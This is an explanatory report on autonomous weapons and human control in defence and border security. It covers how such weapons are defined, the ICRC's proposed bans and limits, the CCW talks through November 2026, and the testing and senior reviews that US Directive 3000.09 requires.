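# Autonomous AI systems in defence and homeland security: assurance when machines act without human confirmation

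## What it means for a weapon or sensor to act without human confirmation

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles or attack radars. Cheaper sensors and better image recognition have since brought the same ability to small drones. Border agencies and police forces use related technology in surveillance towers and in defences against drones. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular arms. They disagree about how much a person must do before a machine uses force. Some of the disagreement is moral and legal, but much of it is about whether anyone can show in advance that a machine will behave acceptably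 when nobody checks its individual actions, which is a factual question.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to look for a mobile rocket launcher. The drone's camera first *detects* something that stands out from the road and the fields. Software then *tracks* it by linking the detections in successive frames into one moving object and predicting where that object will be next. To *classify* the object, the software compares its shape or heat with a stored profile and produces a label with a score, such as "rocket launcher, 92 per cent". The software then *decides*, in the loose sense that it applies rules people have set: the score must exceed a threshold, and the object must lie inside the permitted area. The drone *acts* by diving on the object or releasing a bomb. Finally, a person or a machine must *assess* the damage and determine whether to strike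 again.

Militaries list the steps of an attack slightly differently. A common American list is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026) use it in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* to argue that autonomy belongs to functions rather than whole vehicles, since a weapon can be highly autonomous at one step and not at all at the next.

A person can intervene at any point in this chain, but the point between decision and action matters most. If the machine proposes an attack and must wait for a person to approve it, that approval is *human confirmation*. If the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it, the person is a supervisor, and inattention has the same effect as consent. There may also be no person involved, either because the radio link has failed or because the commander planned it that way. The person's role in the earlier steps matters too. Lundgren and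 Wood find a machine that follows a target a person has already identified much less troubling than one that finds the target and then hands it to a person to follow. In the second case, the person starts from the machine's classification and may have little other information.

### Degrees of human involvement

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, sorts weapons into three categories by the operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the common "loop" terms. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected (human in the loop). An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it (human on the loop). With a *fully autonomous* weapon,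 the operator can neither select targets nor halt the weapon after activation (human out of the loop).

A supervised weapon counts as autonomous in this scheme because the engagement proceeds if the operator does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a "fire and forget" missile, may steer itself to a target that a person picked before launch, with no human confirmation in the last seconds of flight. The department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all three categories, but this does not mean a person must approve each engagement.

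Whether a weapon or sensor acts without human confirmation does not depend on how sophisticated it is. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine that can then operate without external control. Artificial intelligence (AI), the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, is one means of performing the delegated task. Machine learning, in which software learns from data without explicit programming, is one kind of AI.

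A landmine has no software, yet it explodes when someone steps on it, with no operator present. Lundgren and Wood count landmines among the old weapons that fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, along with missile interceptors and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on radars. (The Pentagon explicitly excludes mines from its directive.) A system can also use AI without being autonomous. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes a vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them.

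Machine learning limits what people can know about a weapon beforehand. An engineer can read a gun's rule about the speed and heading of an incoming object, but nobody can tell from inspecting a trained image classifier how it will label a truck under a camouflage net.

### Where familiar systems stand

Naval close-in guns are the standard example of supervision. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles, has an automatic mode in which it searches, tracks, evaluates the threat and fires while the crew watches and can stop it. Patriot, the ground-based air defence system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has one mode in which the crew must approve each launch and another in which it launches unless the crew intervenes. The crew can therefore move the same hardware between two categories by changing a setting. *Increasing Complexity*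 (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, identifies two conditions that have made older defences of this sort easier to control: the user stays beside the weapon, and the target profile is fixed and simple (a projectile in the sky). Neither condition holds for a drone that flies away to find target vehicles among other vehicles.

Loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it, span the whole scale of autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* classifies several of them. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous because operators largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive, though terminal guidance could pursue the selected target if the link failed. The quadcopters with which Ukraine struck Russian airfields in June 2025 were also semi-autonomous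 on most readings. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and onboard software could adjust the flight path after the signal dropped. Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radars since the early 1990s, needs no operator after launch.

Policy can require human confirmation even when a weapon is built to act without it. The defence company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can watch a mission that the drone can carry out alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would put the operator "in the loop". An outside observer could not tell from the drone which arrangement applied, and an army could switch between them without any visible change.

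Claims of autonomous attacks are hard to settle. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Just Security lists Russia's V2U as a weapon that can reportedly find and strike targets unaided, but that description comes from Ukrainian intelligence. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande also call the V2U fully autonomous, yet write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. These judgments are consistent only because they define end-to-end autonomy more strictly, as a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets on its own, which Harpy could do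 thirty years ago.

Border surveillance towers carry no weapon, so the Pentagon's directive does not cover them. A modern tower can detect movement, track it, and label it as a person, a vehicle or an animal on its own. It then alerts an agent, who chooses the response. The tower acts without human confirmation when it filters what it detects, since the agent may never look at what the software labelled an animal. Counter-drone systems also automate detection, tracking and labelling, and add a response, which may be jamming, an interceptor or gunfire. Depending on the product and its setting, either an operator orders that response or the system starts it.

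### Approving a target and approving a category

Saying that a human "authorised" an autonomous strike can mean either of two things. The person may have looked at a particular object and approved an attack on it, or may have approved a type of target, an area and a period of time, with the machine later finding the objects that fit. An American statement to the CCW talks, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), treats the second as a separate scenario, in which the operator activates the weapon without expressly intending to strike any specific target or group.

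The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the objects they attack are military ones. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. He calls the last task individuation. He points out that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher.

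If a person picks the target, people can finish all four tasks before launch. They cannot do so with Harpy, because a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The weapon circles, compares the emissions it receives with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People decided beforehand that such radars are military objectives, built the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon does the rest, including singling out a particular radar. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb leaves more to the machine. Its seeker matches camera images against learned features of a target type, which are only a proxy for what makes the object a lawful target. A signal that matches a known air-defence radar is strong evidence of what is emitting it, while the outline of a vehicle is weaker evidence of what the vehicle is.

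The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that humans must make the legal judgments about an attack, and that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. Users must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, will be lawful. The ICRC wants tight limits on target types, area and duration because a person could not otherwise foresee so much. Sari replies that there is no specific object to verify at activation, so someone or something must complete part of the duty later. He sees three ways to do that. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which slows it down. It can make the assessment itself, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever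 such an assessment would be needed, which makes it much less useful.

Sari's account of the sequence seems right, and it doesn't undermine the ICRC's remedy. A weapon that searches one square kilometre of open sea for twenty minutes has far fewer opportunities for error than one that searches a town for a day, whoever is considered to hold the legal duty during the search.

A group of targets falls between a single target and a category. The Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair of the CCW's expert group drew the same distinction in September 2026, saying that a formation that personnel have themselves identified is a group, but a class within which the system determines what to attack is not. The distinction is harder to apply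 when targets move. An article in Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose or selecting from a category, and who is accountable for a mistake.

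### Assurance, and who becomes responsible for safety

*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The evidence may come from trials, simulation, analysis of the design or records of past use. Developers can set it out in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. Each claim holds only under stated *operating conditions*, meaning the range of places, weather, targets and enemy actions for which the system was designed and tested.

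A weapon with an attentive operator still needs assurance, but the operator may catch some of the designer's errors. If the software labels an ice-cream van a launcher, a person looking at the screen may notice. Without that person, someone must have anticipated the confusion months or years earlier, written a requirement about it and tested for it. The Department of Defense guidebook states that safety responsibilities and risks therefore shift from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It adds that they may struggle with these responsibilities because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or untestable, and opaque software components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios.

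An operator can treat a figure such as the 92 per cent in the drone example as advice. When a weapon acts without confirmation, it attacks if that figure passes a threshold, and whoever set the threshold decided in advance how many wrong attacks to risk for each right one. That person may be an engineer with no knowledge of the battle in question. Commanders still have their legal duties, because the law of armed conflict binds people, not machines, but a commander who activates such a weapon relies on other people's evidence to meet those duties.

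### Why the definitions conflict

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems need assurance evidence, so states and companies have reasons to care what it includes. Lundgren and Wood sort existing definitions into two families. The standard view, which the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch share in substance, covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without further human input. This definition is clear, and it includes landmines as well as drones that learn. The demanding view adds further conditions. In 2017, for example, Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any.

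The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another demanding definition in 2022, under which the weapon must at least change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal and may also be able to alter its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field could never pass the legal review required for new weapons, so every weapon covered by the definition would be ruled out in advance. The objection is fair against weapons that learn in use, but it is too broad against this definition, because the ability to alter rules is optional and a change of internal state may be no more than ordinary software storing a value. Lundgren and Wood instead propose a plain base definition to which users add details as needed about how much autonomy the weapon has, in which functions, and whether it is used against people or objects.

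On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any "combination" of weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target, and so cause loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Delegations had argued over individual words, and the chair removed "identify" from the draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari had urged the group to leave it out because people always do part of the identifying when they build a target profile, and a state might cite that small contribution to argue that its weapon falls outside the text. The word "lethal" excludes fewer systems than it appears to, because the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood note that a weapon used against objects can also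 kill people through falling debris.

Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" instead of "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the earlier wording limited the system to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. It excluded a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts this because, in a network where any of several sensors may supply the target and any of several launchers may fire, the "combination" can change from one engagement to the next. Sensors and software that are not weapons might then need the legal review that weapons undergo.

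Bondar and Mande argue that targets are increasingly selected by the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, so a directive that covers only the drone misses the place where the lethal choice is made. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Their argument is strong when such software triggers strikes directly, because testing each drone separately would not show how the program picks targets for all of them. It is weaker when the software only recommends targets and a person still chooses. CSIS would extend the directive to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, so an intelligence tool that ranks suspects for an analyst could count as a weapon. Sari distinguishes systems that select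 targets from tools that inform a human choice, which would exclude the ranking tool as long as the analyst weighs the choice and doesn't simply click to approve it.

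## The case for binding international limits

Supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest to targets and places where a person can foresee what the weapons will do. The ICRC has published the most detailed proposal. Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, also wants the law to require *meaningful human control*, under which people must understand, direct and limit each use of force. In November 2026 seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the parties to the CCW to start negotiating rules, but got only a weaker commitment.

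### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes two bans. One covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because of either their design or the conditions of use. The other covers weapons that people design or use to target human beings directly. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits:

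- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.
- Users would have to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many strikes it can make.
- Users could activate it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

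A Phalanx gun on a warship in open water would meet these limits with little change. Harpy's targets are military by nature, but it needs no operator after launch, so it would probably have to carry a reliable self-destruct mechanism. An army also could not send it to search a town. A drone that targets individual soldiers would be illegal everywhere, even over a trench line that civilians left years ago.

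According to the ICRC, most of what the proposal requires is already normal practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with a person supervising in real time. Mines are the main exception. The proposal would therefore restrict existing weapons less than those in development, such as swarms and loitering munitions with a wider range of targets.

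The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply than the other, because it sets no threshold. A user must be able to predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and the ICRC names weapons that incorporate machine learning as unlikely to meet that standard. That is too broad if it means all of them. A classifier whose parameters engineers freeze before launch does not change in flight, and testers can measure its error rate, at least in the conditions they have tried. Whether it is predictable enough would depend on the test evidence. The ICRC has a stronger case against weapons that go on learning after activation, and against swarms whose collective behaviour engineers can describe only as a range of probabilities.

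### The legal argument

The ICRC's legal case rests on three rules of the law of armed conflict: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. People must apply all three to particular circumstances. This is hard to do when they activate a weapon, yet the ICRC says users must be satisfied at that point that every possible strike will be lawful.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank almost always meets that test. A civilian bus meets it while carrying troops but not after they get off, so a weapon sent to find the bus may reach it when it is civilian again. Trucks raise a further problem because soldiers and fleeing families may drive the same model.

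The legal status of people can change faster still. The law protects soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are wounded, unconscious or surrendering, but there is no agreed way to surrender. Belgium, Cameroon and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it in sensor data. A civilian's protection can depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but someone who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so.

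An autonomous drone may select individual targets long after launch, including a man crawling away from the previous explosion. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, and artillery is legal, but gunners fire at a place where they believe enemy soldiers are fighting now, and the shell lands soon afterwards. The ICRC adds that a swarm of drones attacking individuals this way on a large scale could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter. This is the strongest part of the legal case, but it does not prove that every such weapon is unlawful. The ICRC writes only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which the risk of violations would not be significant. A drone that could reliably recognise the wounded and the surrendering would weaken the argument.

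*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who doesn't know what the weapon will hit, or who will be nearby, can't estimate the harm or the advantage of a particular strike. States also disagree about how much to include in the comparison. Britain, France and Germany are among those that assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes, such as loitering weapons that destroy radars during a single operation against an air-defence system. But the attack must be a finite event, so an army could not use the benefit of winning the campaign to justify scattered strikes over several weeks.

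*Precautions* require attackers to verify targets, do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concludes that choosing a fast weapon does not excuse an army from precautions that a slower one would have allowed. If another weapon would have let a person intervene before the strike, the law may require the army to use it. What is feasible depends partly on military needs, however, so a ship's crew facing several incoming missiles may have no feasible slower alternative.

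### The moral argument

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In August 2026 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). Such statements rest on the idea that killing a person can be right only if someone has judged that this person may be killed. A machine registers that sensor readings match a profile, without making that judgment. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST described this as reducing human life to data and machine operations.

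On this view, a drone that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do would still wrong the lawful targets it killed. Critics can reply that the target dies either way, and that rejecting a more accurate weapon would lead to more civilian deaths. Defenders of the ban can answer that states already forbid some ways of harming soldiers whom it is legal to kill. Although most people would rather be blinded than killed, states agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness.

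The moral argument does not fit the line the ICRC draws between targeting people and targeting military objects. The ICRC would allow a drone to recognise a tank's outline and destroy it, killing a crew whom nobody has judged individually. If dignity requires a human judgment about each person killed, these strikes are wrong too. The legal argument explains the line better, because a person's status as a lawful target can change, whereas a tank's is stable.

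Weapons that target people may not stay on battlefields, which is also a practical reason to single them out. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police could adopt them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire them. A ban on these weapons still has no agreed place in the talks. The Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which appeared twelve days after the November conference, urges states to take up the ban again.

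### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in "Killer Robots" (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers are hard to blame if they warned that the machine might choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less their work determines what it does. The officer who sent the aircraft did not order that attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can fairly be blamed, using such a weapon is unethical.

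The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to activate a weapon, including the risks they knew about or should have known about. The United States and the ICRC agree on this. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes the American position that accountability stays with commanders, operators, and the people who design or approve the systems. The ICRC likewise insists that a human always makes the decision to attack. It argues that because commanders are legally responsible for every strike, it is wrong for them to launch a weapon whose strikes they cannot foresee.

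The reply works well against Sparrow's own example, in which the aircraft has something like reasons of its own. Present weapons match sensor data to profiles that people have built or trained, and people choose where to send the weapons. A version of the problem remains, though. Suppose a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The engineers met their specification, the testers followed their plan, and the commander relied on the test report. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so a court might convict nobody, even though the state is still responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation.

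Ordinary weapons can produce the same result, for example when a bomb's steering fins jam. Autonomy changes how often this could happen and how well a commander can judge the risk in advance. The ICRC's limits on area and duration would help, because a commander who could foresee what the weapon would do can more fairly be blamed if it goes wrong.

Mako and Al-Thani doubt the American position for a different reason. In Gaza, Israeli operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system identified as a target. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets it recommended. But its use suggests that armed forces can formally keep a responsible person in the process without that person exercising much judgment.

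Records could settle some of these disputes. To show that a commander was responsible, investigators would need to know which area, time limit, target types and confidence threshold the commander chose, and which test results, faults and intelligence about civilians the commander knew about. Supporters of a treaty need the same records. They also need the weapon's software version, its sensor images, the label and score behind each strike, and the state of the radio link, to check whether the weapon stayed within its limits and whether a supervisor could have stopped it. Someone defending Sparrow's conclusion would look for a case in which complete records show an unlawful killing and no human fault.

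Much of this evidence may not survive. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it hits the target, and jamming can stop it from transmitting data before then. The launching unit would then have only the settings and the orders. The draft text that the CCW's expert group considered in 2026 included a traceability requirement, but outsiders can use a log only if the state that carried out the strike releases it.

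### The CCW talks and the November 2026 conference

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a draft from 2024 onwards. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

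The July 2026 draft contained much of what the ICRC wanted. It prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for human judgment and control, with specific measures to achieve them, and for tests in realistic and variable conditions. It did not ban targeting people, and it dropped an earlier clause that limited targets to objects military by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the clause but still considered the draft strong enough to start negotiations. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, after the group's final session in September, Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

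Outside the CCW, support for resolutions on autonomous weapons appears overwhelming, but fewer governments want a binding treaty. The General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for another in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions do not oblige anyone to accept a treaty. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, so some thirty governments supported the October resolution without having endorsed a treaty.

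The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Before it met, the seven states proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, and some formal meetings had to be cancelled as a result. Delegates argued over a handful of words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

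The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in meetings during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Thalif Deen for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that the text uses "elaborate" where treaty supporters wanted "negotiate", and that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The mandate leaves the legal form open, so the result could be a binding protocol or a voluntary code, and any one party can block it. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

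The six powers whose positions matter most do not form a single bloc:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules and any fixed standard of control. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". |
| Russia | Opposes binding rules, and voted against the First Committee's 2023 resolution. |
| China | Abstained in 2023. In 2022 it proposed banning a narrow class of weapons, defined partly by the impossibility of stopping them once they start. |
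| Britain | Has held that existing law is enough. In 2022 it joined the United States and four other countries in proposing non-binding principles. |
| France and Germany | In 2022 they joined five other European states in proposing to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulate the rest. |

The 2023 votes come from a UN meeting report that Computer Weekly cited, and the American wording comes from Mako and Al-Thani. China's position lets it support a ban in principle, but a drone with a working recall command could fall outside that ban even if it chose all its own targets. The Franco-German position is closer to the ICRC's in structure, but it would allow weapons that target people if they could comply with existing law.

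### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that existing law already demands human judgment where it matters, and that a single threshold would suit some weapons and missions poorly. A counter-drone gun under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. The ICRC concedes part of this, writing that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already lead to many of the limits it wants. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to carry out such reviews. The United States is not a party but requires them under its own policy.

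Governments review their own weapons, and they disagree about what the law requires of autonomous ones. Two states could examine the same image-matching drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. A treaty would give them a common answer. The ICRC's proposal would also tighten the law. An attack near civilians is now legal if the expected harm is not excessive, but the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent. Its proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would apply even to a weapon that had passed a careful review. Whether existing law is enough therefore depends on whether the added protection is worth the lost military options.

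### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Verification is a more serious difficulty. An inspector can count missiles, but the feature that makes a drone illegal may be an entry in its target library, which its owner can change after the inspection. Evidence that a user kept to limits on area and duration is mainly in the user's own logs. An autonomous strike can also look the same from the ground as one by a remote pilot.

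Other weapons treaties work with little inspection. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty relies mainly on states' own annual reports, with fact-finding missions as a fallback, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system at all. Violations would be much harder to prove for autonomous drones than for mines, because a buried mine is itself proof, whereas investigators would have to show that a drone chose its own target. They could sometimes recover software from wreckage, and repeated strikes on individual people in places where jamming had cut every radio link might raise suspicion. Such evidence could expose a systematic violator but not an occasional one. A treaty could therefore guide states that intend to comply, but it would give rivals little assurance of each other's compliance.

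### Whether it would matter if military powers stayed out

A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the countries most able to build and use autonomous weapons. Supporters point to the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. In a position paper, the ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, but acknowledges that mines persist because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. Five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have since left the treaty, citing the Russian threat.

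Drones are probably harder to renounce than mines were. Deen notes that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said they caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Human pilots fly most drones today, but an army that depends on them has a strong reason to want versions that work without a pilot. The ICRC's best answer is that states can act early. They banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. The opportunity to do the same with autonomous drones is shrinking. ABC News reports that activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely.

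Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to go ahead regardless. Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. That is one more than the minimum, but it doesn't commit them to voting to override the major powers. Those powers may also keep their veto under Article 8, because it provides for states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

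Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Norway and others did when they began the Oslo Process in 2007 to ban cluster munitions. Rauf expects that choice to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 meetings produce. A separate treaty could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW draft lacks. It would bind only the states that joined, although it might also influence what their allies buy and what arms companies can sell to them.

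## The case for human judgment backed by testing and review

The United States and Britain have argued that existing law can govern autonomous weapons without a treaty. They accept that a weapon may choose its own targets if people set its limits and tests show that it stays within them. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment before activating a weapon as well as during an attack. A commander who understands how the weapon behaves and has set the area, duration and type of target may have made a better decision than a tired operator approving targets one at a time. This holds only if the evidence about the weapon's behaviour is good, because that evidence replaces a person's final check.

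The fullest statement of this position is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets out the three categories of weapon described in the first section. The department issued the first version in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Lawfare, the revision was meant to clarify the policy without changing its substance. Some leaders inside the department had read the original as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, and outsiders often thought it banned them.

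### What every weapon must satisfy

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that department policy had never used that phrase, and the revised text does not use it either. A US white paper for the 2018 CCW talks explained that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not mean manual control. A crew that launches Harpy could therefore meet the standard without seeing the radar it destroys.

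The directive also requires tests of every such weapon, however the department buys it. Engineers first verify and validate the hardware and software, which means checking that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Realistic trials follow, including a search for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Together these must give "sufficient confidence" on three points:

- The weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
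- It completes engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it breaks off or asks the operator for further input.
- It is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

The second point resembles the limits on area and duration that the ICRC wants, but the directive lets commanders set the numbers. It also omits the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people and its proposed rule that civilians must be absent. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

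The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, spoofing (false signals that a sensor takes for real ones) and decoys as well as software faults. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements (uses of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack) to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. That is reasonable, since any weapon that fires will sometimes hit the wrong thing. Someone must still decide how often is acceptable, because the directive gives no figure. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

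Operators must be able to tell from the controls what the system will do and what they have to do themselves. They also need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. The principles do not require a person to have that ability throughout an attack, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy them when the radio link is down.

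### Two senior reviews

Most new autonomous weapons for attack must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding, in addition to the legal review the department requires for all weapons.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
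| Human judgment | The design lets people exercise it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and the training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Testers have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
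| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review comes fairly late. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, so laboratories can build early prototypes and test them in field experiments without senior approval. The second review is harder to avoid because "fielding" includes any operational use, even of a prototype.

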